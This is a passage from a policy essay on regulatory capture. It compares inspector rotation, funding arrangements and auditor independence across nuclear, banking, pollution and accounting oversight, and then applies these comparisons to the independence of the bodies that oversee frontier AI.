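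Ball and colleagues estimate that never sending an investigator to the same plant twice would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. That looks optimistic, because only a third of the inspections were repeat visits. If each inspection counted equally, removing their extra risk would cut recalls by about 9%. The true figure could be higher if the plants with repeat visits also had the most recalls. Even at 9%, the travel would cost less than $20,000 for each recall prevented.

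Ball and colleagues measured inspectors' experience of a single plant, so these results don't necessarily conflict with the evidence that utility commissioners with more years in the job were stricter. Rotation can limit familiarity with a plant without losing experience of the job, provided that inspectors agree to move instead of resigning.

### Tour limits at American nuclear plants

The NRC has faced that problem since 1978, when it began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants. Inspectors based in regional offices had spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants. Residents are there every working day and usually live nearby. The agency discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022), and limits how long they can stay at one plant.

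That limit has changed many times. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) gives the early history, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the latest change.

| Date | Longest tour at one plant | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving house |
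| 1984 | No fixed limit | Fear of losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity and a fresh look at each plant |
| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | Saving $1.75 million in moving costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts |

Every time the NRC loosened the limit, the main reason was staffing or money. In 1981 it also concluded that objectivity had not been a problem so far, but it had little way of knowing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the policy two years later, and its report, *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation For Maintaining Objectivity Of Resident Inspectors*, describes the agency's tests of objectivity as limited. Canada's regulator told GAO that it had kept inspectors at plants for about twenty years without making them move and had found no case of lost objectivity, but this is weak reassurance unless the regulator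 had a good way of looking for one.

As of 1983, the NRC had not forced any resident inspector to move, because it feared many would resign. A move cost an inspector about $7,700 on average. The agency's yearly loss of reactor inspectors had risen from 3.5% to 17% when it first reassigned regional inspectors to plants. Residents also told GAO they needed one to two years to get comfortable with a plant. Some said that after a couple of years they began to see patterns among seemingly isolated faults, which pointed to deeper problems. GAO advised the NRC to encourage moves but not require them, have supervisors visit more often, and send residents to other plants for about two weeks at a time.

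Many residents left long before they reached the limit. In November 1997, ordinary residents had been at their current plants for an average of 1.36 years and senior residents for 2.13 years. Callan also reported that 22.3% of residents had left the programme in the previous fiscal year, twice the share three years earlier. By the residents' own estimate, many were still learning their plants, so inexperience was probably a greater risk for the NRC at the time than familiarity.

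In 2024 the agency made it easier for inspectors to stay at the same reactor site by letting managers give them more than one tour there, even back to back, but it kept the seven-year limit. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) pointed out that the two policies were inconsistent. It was investigating a complaint about an inspector who had finished a tour at one plant, worked as an NRC engineer dealing with the plant's owner, and then taken a post at the owner's neighbouring plant. The inspector general found no breach of policy.

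When the NRC raised the limit to ten years in September 2025, it told its staff to assess later how the change affected recruitment and retention, but not whether it made inspectors less strict. Commissioner Hanson voted for the change shortly before the president dismissed him, and his written comments also supported it purely on staffing grounds (Hanson, 2025, *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042*). The agency could test the effect on strictness fairly cheaply by comparing what resident inspectors find, and what visiting inspectors find that the residents missed, in the residents' second, fifth and ninth years at a plant.

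The NRC tracks whether resident inspectors get experience elsewhere as a measure of objectivity. Aird (2026) reports in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* that this measure was red, the worst rating, and attributes the result to the government shutdown. At facilities that make nuclear fuel, residents must spend at least a week each year inspecting another site. They also normally may not return to the same facility, even after working elsewhere, according to the NRC's *Fuel Cycle Resident Inspection Program* (2026). That is stricter than the 2024 policy for reactors.

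### Exceptions at the bank regulators

American bank regulators have rotation rules too, but these leave out some influential people. At the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the examiner in charge of a large bank must move to a different bank every five years. Team leads, who report to that examiner, must change positions every ten years but can stay at the same bank, so a team lead could spend ten years on a bank's credit risk and another ten on its asset management. The deputy comptrollers above them don't have to rotate at all, though those in the role had served only about three and a half years on average, according to GAO's *OCC Could Better Address Risk of Regulatory Capture* (2019).

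The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rotates its examiners in charge but not its case managers for large banks. These case managers are each bank's main contact and review the examiners' reports. The Federal Reserve and the OCC rotate people in similar roles every five years. In interviews for GAO's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Should Address Weaknesses in Their Process* (2024), examiners at two banks described biased behaviour by case managers, including informal meetings with the banks that may have been inappropriate. Some examiners also said that managers had changed or deleted findings without consulting them.

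GAO recommended that the FDIC rotate these case managers, but the FDIC disagreed. GAO repeated the recommendation in a 2026 letter, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. The interviews justify concern about case managers, but they don't show that long service caused the behaviour, because GAO did not compare new case managers with long-serving ones. GAO bases its case for rotation mainly on economic theory about collusion and general principles of internal control.

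The OCC doesn't appear to have tested how rotation affects strictness either, judging by its own assessment of capture risk. GAO found in 2019 that this assessment considered only the tone of the OCC's press coverage and the extent to which examiners rotated. Counting rotations can show whether managers follow the policy, but not whether it prevents capture.

### When two agencies take turns

Rotating examiners does little good if the whole agency has become lenient. A second agency could solve this problem if it is stricter.

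Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors were about twice as likely as state supervisors to downgrade the same banks, so the choice of agency can make a large difference. Comparing agencies by their ratings of different banks would normally be unfair, because American banks have some choice of supervisor. If weak banks preferred lenient supervisors, those supervisors would have more reason to downgrade their banks and might look strict.

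The alternating schedule avoids this problem because each bank faces both supervisors in turn. Anything lasting about the bank, such as cautious owners or a weak local economy, affects both supervisors' results. In any quarter, federal supervisors are responsible for some banks and state supervisors for others, so a national recession also affects both groups. The fixed timetable came from a 1994 law meant to spare banks two examinations a year, so nobody designed it to send strict supervisors to troubled banks.

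The study covered only banks that had received one of the two best ratings at their last examination, and most were small. It therefore provides little evidence of how the agencies would have treated a very large bank such as Washington Mutual, or one already in trouble.

It also measures a difference between agencies, not a benefit of rotation. Measuring that benefit would require comparing banks that alternated with similar banks that kept the same supervisor throughout. Suppose a federal examination has a 20% chance of catching a given weakness and a more lenient state examination has a 10% chance. Over two examinations, alternating between the agencies would have a 28% chance of catching it, which is better than using the state agency both times (19%) but worse than using the federal agency both times (36%).

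Alternating between agencies may still be worthwhile when nobody knows which is stricter, because it lets people find out. A strict examination can also have a lasting effect. State supervisors did not systematically reverse federal downgrades, and banks held more capital after federal examinations. A less predictable schedule would make it harder for banks to make their books look better just before a federal examination.

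### Moving supervision to the centre

In 2014 the euro area moved supervision of its largest banks from national authorities to a central system led by the European Central Bank. The transfer was permanent, but like a rotation, it replaced supervisors who had long-standing relationships with the banks.

*Supranational supervision* compared how much capital different banks had to hold against loans to the same company, so differences in borrowers' riskiness could not explain the results. Banks under the central supervisor had to hold more capital than banks under a national one. National supervisors had also favoured larger banks, and the central supervisor ended this favouritism.

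But the central supervisor knew less about the banks. The banks' own risk models contained less information under central supervision. Particularly risky lending also moved to smaller banks, which the national authorities still supervised. Companies that got most of their funding from the more tightly supervised banks had lower sales and employment.

Distance from the banks therefore seems to have made supervision more even-handed but less well informed. The fall in sales and employment could mean that the central supervisor was too strict, or that national supervisors had been letting banks make loans that were riskier than they appeared.

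### Changing the auditor

Familiarity may also make company auditors less strict, although they are private accountants and have a separate conflict of interest because the companies they audit pay them. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand over after five years, but the same firm can keep the work indefinitely. The European Union generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms after ten years, though some countries allow extensions.

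Research on rotating audit partners gives mixed results. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), by Lennox, Wu and Zhang, found that auditors of Chinese companies corrected draft accounts more often in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year. Departing partners may have been more careful because they knew someone would soon look at their work, and new partners may have noticed things their predecessors had missed. But *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, found little such benefit in the United States and no evidence that audit quality declined during a partner's tenure. The partners' five-year terms may be too short for a decline to appear, or American auditors may face enough other checks.

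For decades, Italy has required companies to change audit firms after at most nine years, split into three terms. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) found that audits improved in the last term, when the firm could not be reappointed. This suggests that the hope of keeping the client had weakened the earlier audits, since familiarity alone should have made the last term the worst. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), also studying Italy, found that accounts were of lower quality in the first three years after a change of firm than in later years, as one would expect if new auditors need time to learn the business.

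### How long should a tour last?

The best length for a tour depends on how quickly an inspector learns a site and how quickly familiarity makes them less strict. In an example with invented numbers, an inspector can recognise 50% of a site's faults in the first year, 80% in the second and 90% after that. The inspector reports every recognised fault in the first year, but the share reported falls by five percentage points each year.

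| Year at the site | Faults recognised | Share of those reported | Faults reported | Yearly average if the tour ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 80% | 95% | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 90% | 90% | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| 4 | 90% | 85% | 76.5% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 72.0% | 71.1% |
| 6 | 90% | 75% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| 7 | 90% | 70% | 63.0% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 90% | 55% | 49.5% | 64.8% |

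Since another inspector takes over and starts learning from the beginning, the agency should choose the tour with the highest yearly average. If *k*(*t*) is the share of faults an inspector recognises in year *t* and *s*(*t*) is the share of those the inspector reports, the average for a tour of *T* years is

*A*(*T*) = [*k*(1)*s*(1) + … + *k*(*T*)*s*(*T*)]/*T*.

In this example, an inspector should stay another year as long as that year would be better than the average so far. The fifth year's 72% is above the four-year average of 70.9%, but the sixth year's 67.5% is below the five-year average of 71.1%, so the best tour is five years. The inspector performs best in the third year, but rotating them then would bring in beginners too often.

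The best tour length depends on how fast strictness fades. If the share reported falls by 15 points a year, the best tour is three years. If it falls by two points a year, the best tour is seven, and staying for ten lowers the average by only about half a point. With the original five-point fall, staying for ten years instead of five lowers the average by more than six points. The harm from the NRC's ten-year limit therefore depends on how fast strictness fades at a reactor, and neither the commission's decision nor Hanson's vote includes an estimate of that rate. The FDA results can't provide one, because occasional visits to a factory are very different from working at a reactor every day.

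Vacancies also make longer tours more attractive. In the five-point example, if the post stays empty for six months after each departure, the best tour length rises from five years to six.

An agency can soften the trade-off by keeping two inspectors at each site and replacing them at different times, so one always knows the site well. It can also let inspectors return to a site but not make two visits in a row, which is the other policy that Ball and colleagues tested. About 73% of the repeat visits in their data directly followed a visit by the same investigator, so this rule would have affected most of them. Both approaches need enough qualified inspectors, and rotation is harder in an industry with few companies. If there are only three companies and each tour lasts three years, an inspector who keeps rotating will return to the first company after six years away, possibly dealing with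 the same people.

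## Does it matter who pays the overseer?

Italian auditors seem to have been lenient because they hoped to keep their clients, and a government overseer may be tempted to do the same if the companies it examines fund it. If the government funds it instead, the overseer depends on politicians, so neither source of money makes it fully independent.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can threaten the money | How |
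|---|---|---|---|
| Annual government budget | Occupational Safety and Health Administration | Legislators and the government | Cutting next year's budget, or threatening to |
| Levy on industry set by law | NRC | Whoever approves the agency's budget | Shrinking the budget, and the levy with it |
| Fees that follow the customer | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | Any large company | Moving to another supervisor |
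| Direct payment by the inspected company | Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India | The company | Hiring somebody else |

### Banks that can leave

Industry fees originally served to protect federal bank supervisors from politicians. Congress kept the supervisors out of the annual budget process, and banks paid the OCC's examiners directly. According to an OCC history quoted in the Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault*, this was done to insulate the examiners from the pressures of federal budgeting.

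Fees create a different problem if a bank can take them elsewhere. American Banker's *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*, an opinion piece, reports that more than 95% of the OCC's $1.1 billion revenue in one year came from banks that had chosen a national charter. A bank can swap that charter for a state one, and according to the OCC's *Public Information*, a bank that leaves before a cut-off date avoids the full half-yearly fee.

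The OCC also adds a surcharge for banks that need more supervision, according to its *Notice of fees semiannual assessment*. That is fair to the other banks, which would otherwise have to pay for the extra work. But it means a bank's bill can rise just as its supervisor becomes more worried about it, when the bank already has a reason to look for a gentler supervisor.

The danger is greatest when a few companies provide much of the money. If a company that pays 15% of an agency's costs leaves, the agency must either cut its spending by 15% or charge the remaining companies about 18% more. A letter to American Banker warned that the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which later lost Washington Mutual, was in this position, and that raising its fees might only drive more thrifts away.

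The FDIC has a safer arrangement. Since 1935 it has been able to charge banks an annual assessment on their deposits. An insured bank owes this whichever agency supervises it, so the FDIC loses no income when a bank switches supervisors.

It is hard to measure whether fees make supervisors lenient, because the banks that pay the most are also the largest, and large banks differ from small ones in many other ways. Kisin and Manela (2014) dealt with this in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* by using kinks in supervisors' fee schedules. Suppose a supervisor charges $100 for each extra million dollars of assets up to $1 billion, and $60 for each extra million after that. If leniency also increases with size, but more slowly above $1 billion, fees are the likely reason, since little else about a bank should change abruptly at that point.

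Kisin and Manela found that supervisors were more lenient toward banks that paid higher fees. They compared banks of similar size, so their estimate reflects the effect of slightly more revenue from a bank that stays with its supervisor. The fear of losing a bank could have a much larger effect, especially on a supervisor with only a few big customers.

Fees may also help explain why federal supervisors were stricter than state ones with the same banks. State-chartered banks pay their state for supervision, but the FDIC and the Federal Reserve have traditionally not charged them for examinations, so the federal supervisors had no fee to lose. But federal and state agencies also differ in other ways, and Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* attributes the gap to institutional design and incentives in general.

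Fees alone can't explain leniency. After Congress abolished the OTS, most of its thrifts moved to the OCC, which also relied on fees. *The death of a regulator*, by Granja and Leuz, found that supervision of these thrifts nevertheless became stricter. The OCC may have had a stricter culture. The thrifts also had one fewer supervisor to choose from, which would have made a threat to leave less convincing. Under the stricter supervision, the former OTS banks increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10%.

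### Reactors that cannot

American nuclear companies pay for most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) work, but they have no other regulator to go to. By law, the NRC must recover approximately all of its budget from applicants and licensees, except for certain excluded activities such as international work and support for state regulators. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (NRC, 2026) sets out the calculation.

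Congress approved a budget of $971.5 million. After subtracting $152.6 million for excluded activities and making a small billing adjustment, the NRC had to collect $818.8 million. It expected $188.2 million of this from charges for particular services, such as reviewing an application, billed at a standard rate of $337 an hour. The rest came from annual fees. The 95 operating reactors owed $527.6 million between them, or about $5.55 million each.

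The NRC works out its fees after Congress has set the budget, so it gains no revenue by pleasing a company. If one reactor closed and the NRC still had to collect the same $527.6 million, each of the other 94 would owe about $59,000 more. Strictness doesn't bring in extra money either, because when inspectors bill more hours, the NRC has less to collect in annual fees.

The annual fee is unlikely to have caused the NRC's leniency toward Davis-Besse in 2001, because FirstEnergy owed the fee whether or not the agency made the company shut the reactor a few weeks early.

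Companies can still threaten the NRC's funding indirectly by lobbying Congress, which sets its budget. The agency was already recovering nearly all of its budget from licensees in 1998, when Senator Domenici threatened it with deep cuts. Industry funding may encourage this lobbying, because companies that pay for an agency have a direct interest in making it smaller and can reasonably complain if it wastes their money.

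The president has some control too. Executive Order 14300 directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to enforce deadlines by capping its service fees, and caps took effect in August 2026 for reviews that end in a final safety evaluation. The NRC expects the caps to make costs predictable and its work more efficient. They could also discourage reviewers from asking further questions once a review's fees reach the cap.

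The companies' money also did not protect the NRC's workforce. The NRC's budget rose by $27.4 million in 2026, but the number of staff working directly on its mission fell by about 121, or 7%, mainly because of the government's deferred resignation programme and other voluntary departures. Cost recovery therefore protects the NRC from an individual company but gives it little protection from Congress or the president.

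### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on company-paid auditors comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports the results.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid an audit firm, which visited in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent its report to the plant and the regulator.

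Gujarat's audit system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports. A rotation rule already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use, and its review of them was mostly a formality.

A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Plants that reported a payment had paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, about $200. At those prices, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported. A plant that wanted a clean report had no reason to pay for real measurements, and an auditor with a reputation for leniency could expect more business.

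The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the usual system and made several changes for the other 233.

The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant, and the plant had to accept it. They paid the auditors from a central pool of money raised for the study. The fee was fixed at 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

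Near the end of the second year, the colleges carried out the same checks at a sample of plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat checks in the same range | 19% | 14% |
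| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but repeat checks found that 59% broke it. The auditors seem to have preferred figures just below the limit because these showed compliance without looking suspiciously good.

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at reformed plants, so the drop in false reports wasn't simply due to better auditors choosing to join the reformed system.

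A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the reformed plants also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. This pattern fits the way the regulator punished violations. The regulator seldom closed a plant or cut off its power for a small violation but often did so, or threatened to, when pollution exceeded ten times the limit, so accurate reports put the worst polluters at the greatest risk of punishment.

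The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers had good reason to think the extreme readings were real, since the same plants had polluted heavily before. They tentatively estimated that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, though the cost figure leaves out part of what plants spent on cutting pollution.

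### Which change worked?

Every reformed plant got all the changes, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. To find out, the researchers would have needed separate groups of plants, some with only random assignment, others with only repeat checks, and so on. With 473 plants, each group would have been too small for a clear result.

The changes also depended on one another, so even one that would do nothing by itself might have been essential to the package. If a central pool pays a fixed fee but plants still choose their auditors, the plants can pick lenient ones. Repeat checks are a weak deterrent if auditors still win customers by being known as lenient. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring anything, and without checks an auditor could keep a higher fee and invent the readings as before.

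The timing of changes in auditors' reports suggests that checking and rewarding accuracy helped. Reported pollution at the reformed plants fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the usual system if one of their other clients had recently had a repeat check, perhaps because they realised that any plant could be rechecked. But something else could have changed at the same moments, and neither finding separates the effect of who pays the auditor from the effect of who chooses the auditor.

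The experiment also lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues point out that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors. That would recreate the old problem one level up, and the experiment was too short to show how long it would take.

### American auditing after Enron

The United States faced the same conflict of interest in financial auditing and put a public overseer above the auditors. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and $27 million for other work, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

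At the time, the accounting profession largely policed itself. The Public Oversight Board supervised the system with money from the accountants' own association. In 2000, the SEC asked the board to review whether the large firms were following the rules on independence, but the association's section for audit firms refused to pay for the reviews. The firms could therefore prevent a review from starting, so they did not have to dispute its findings.

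Congress replaced this arrangement in 2002 with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, sets standards for audits and can punish violations. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies and securities brokers, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. The levy falls mainly on audit firms' clients, and a firm that dislikes an inspection can't withhold the money. But Congress left the auditors' own conflict of interest in place, because companies still choose and pay them. Independent directors must now do the hiring, however, and the law now bars auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit.

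Funding the PCAOB through a levy did not prevent leaks of its confidential inspection plans. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing badly in the board's inspections. In 2015 it hired one of the board's inspectors, who brought a confidential list of the KPMG audits that the board planned to examine that year. Other PCAOB staff, including one who was hoping for a job at KPMG, later leaked more information. In 2016 KPMG used a leaked list to go back over audits before the inspectors arrived.

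A KPMG partner reported the leaks in February 2017, and the firm told the regulators. In April it announced that it had dismissed six people, including the head of its American audit practice. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 over the leaks and its staff's cheating on training tests.

The leaks came from the movement of staff between the regulator and KPMG, which a levy does not prevent. They also didn't require any inspector to be lenient, because an honest inspector who examined a file that KPMG had just improved would have formed too high an opinion of the firm's work.

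The more recent pressure on the PCAOB has come from the SEC, which appoints its members and approves its budget and levy. Since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling, the SEC can also dismiss members at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but that provision did not become law.

In January 2026 the SEC approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the levy by 18.4% to $306 million (Ho 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The PCAOB planned to reduce its staff of 864 by 47 and cut the chair's salary by 52%. The SEC also removed four of the five board members and appointed Demetrios Logothetis as chair (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*).

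The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called control of the budget part of "a crucial check" on the board and said that the levy works as a tax on public companies, according to the Auditor Liability Bulletin's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026). He had already criticised the board's salaries when the SEC considered its 2008 budget, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. The cuts may therefore reflect a sincere belief in cheaper regulation, even though they also benefit the companies that pay the levy and perhaps the firms that the board inspects. They are clearly a form of political control, but they don't show capture without evidence of more lenient inspections.

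| | KPMG leaks | SEC control |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions first shifted | 2015, when the leaks began, though inspectors may not have become more lenient | No documented shift in inspections by January 2026 |
| Insiders documented it | February 2017 | None yet |
| The public learned of it | April 2017 | January 2026, for the budget cuts |

The PCAOB began inspecting firms in 2003, and the leaks started about 12 years later. They compromised inspections of one firm for about two years, which is not a lasting shift in the board's decisions. The PCAOB is therefore a censored case for industry capture after about 23 years.

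### Paying and choosing

The power to choose and dismiss the overseer seems to matter more than where the money comes from. Nuclear companies pay for most of the NRC's work, but the agency has no budgetary reason to fear losing any one of them. Banks also pay the OCC but, unlike nuclear companies, they can move to another regulator.

Evidence from Italian auditing comes closest to separating the effect of who pays the auditor from the effect of who chooses it, because audits improved in an audit firm's last permitted term even though the client was still paying. The Gujarat experiment is much better designed but can't separate the two, because it removed the plants' choice of auditor and their control of the payment together. A study of credit ratings by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, provides another hint. It compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid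 by investors, and found that their ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency had more business at stake.

The source of the money still matters if the payer can decide how much to give. The accountants' association stopped reviews by refusing to pay for them, without dismissing anyone. To prevent this, a levy needs a fixed legal formula and preferably a multi-year budget. Even then, politicians can replace the people in charge, as the SEC did at the PCAOB. Preventing companies from dismissing an overseer protects it from capture but may leave it just as exposed to political control.

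*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes overseeing frontier AI on the model of bank supervision, with supervisors who work inside a company but are paid by the state or from a levy. It would set up this arrangement by contract, and notes that New York's banks once supervised one another by agreement, through a clearing house that could expel members. A contract can work, but a company may be able to negotiate its terms or refuse to renew it, which it can't do with a levy imposed by law.

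The paper also mentions regulatory markets, in which companies buy oversight from government-licensed private supervisors. Gujarat's auditors were licensed too, and their customers still looked for lenient ones. The outside auditors that AI companies have agreed to hire under a White House accord could face the same pressure if each company picks its own. A public body could instead assign the auditors and have somebody else repeat a random sample of their tests, while the companies still paid.

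## How independent are the bodies that oversee frontier AI, and what has changed since 2023?

Britain and the United States both announced institutes to test frontier AI models in November 2023. Neither institute could make a company hand over a model, and neither can today. The European Union and three American states have since passed laws that carry penalties, and six companies have promised to hire outside auditors.

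| Body | Began | Legal powers | Budget and payer | Rules on leaving staff | Who controls access to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | November 2023 | Cannot compel access | About $80 million a year, from taxpayers | Civil service rules, which can restrict new jobs for up to two years | Companies, though the White House has intervened |
| CAISSI (US) | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | Cannot compel access | $10 million a year, from taxpayers | Federal limits on contacting the former agency | Companies, under a voluntary federal scheme |
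| EU AI Office | 2024 | Can demand documents and test models; the Commission can fine developers | Part of the European Commission's budget | The Commission can restrict conflicting jobs for two years | The office, if it uses its powers |
| State regulators | Laws in force from January 2026 (California) and January 2027 (New York, Illinois) | Can penalise companies that break rules on safety plans and incident reports | State funds; New York's financial regulator normally charges the industries it supervises | State ethics laws | Companies |
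| Company-paid auditors | Accord of September 2026; Illinois audits from 2028 | Depend on the contract | The audited company | None set by the accord | The audited company |

AISI's budget in the table is an estimate. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth as much as its British counterpart. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget is nearly a hundred times CAISSI's. If an experienced tester costs $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 testers, with nothing left for computing. A centre that small probably has to rely on the companies' own engineers to explain their models.

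None of the three government testing bodies has the formal independence of a separate commission. They belong to the US Commerce Department, the British government and the European Commission, each of which also wants its domestic AI industry to grow. The United States ended a similar arrangement for nuclear power in 1975, and Japan did so in 2012.

### Laws with penalties

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so there is very little enforcement to judge the office by.

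Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that companies weakened the European rules before enforcement began. They cite a report that the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies helped to draft, became weaker at each stage until its protections for human rights were optional. That could be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, or ordinary bargaining over an ambitious first draft. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare the drafts with what companies asked for and the reasons the drafters gave for each change.

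California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require large AI developers to describe what they do, by publishing safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents. Officials depend on the company for nearly all the information in its framework. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, and the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A state regulator could therefore be completely independent and still have little effect on a developer.

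### CAISSI and the White House

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The change moved the emphasis from safety toward standards and innovation, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commerce Department also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre therefore had to both test American companies' products and defend those companies abroad, a dual role much like the FAA's before 1996.

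The second change seems cosmetic. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days, reportedly over past work at Anthropic, though ABC News gives no reason. If that was the reason, the administration may have been guarding against a conflict of interest, or it may have objected to Anthropic in particular. Its treatment of candidates from other AI companies would help show which. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the head of the standards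 agency has been acting director since then.

Such rapid turnover among an agency's heads can be a sign of political influence, but only two have left, and one of them resigned.

The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to ABC News. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a staff shortage or a worry that the reports would help attackers. The centre could address that worry by publishing its conclusions without technical details. Until it publishes something, outsiders can't tell whether its findings have become more lenient.

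In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). About six months earlier, around the time of the April dismissal, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

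A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which the official said showed that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. Supporters say the move could also give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or alter or mute findings to please the technology industry.

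Both could be right, because staff who work close to the president's advisers have a better chance of influencing a decision but take a greater risk when they report something the advisers don't want to hear. If the supporters are right, the centre's budget should grow and its reports should resume, but neither had happened by early November.

The White House also has its own interest in the test results. By July it was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026). Officials could be embarrassed if a model they had approved for wider use tested badly, or if one they had held back tested well.

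CAISI has come under political control. This would become capture if the White House softened the centre's findings to benefit the industry. Weingast would expect an industry that has won over politicians to influence an agency through them in this way. Nobody has published evidence of a softened finding. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but its motive is unclear. It may want credible tests, or it may prefer dealing with one friendly federal tester to dealing with several states.

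The centre first lost independence about 19 months after its founding if the 2025 change of mission counts as a loss, or almost two and a half years after its founding if the dismissal of the director was the first loss. The public learned of the White House's role in managing the centre about six months after that role began.

### AISI and the 17 days

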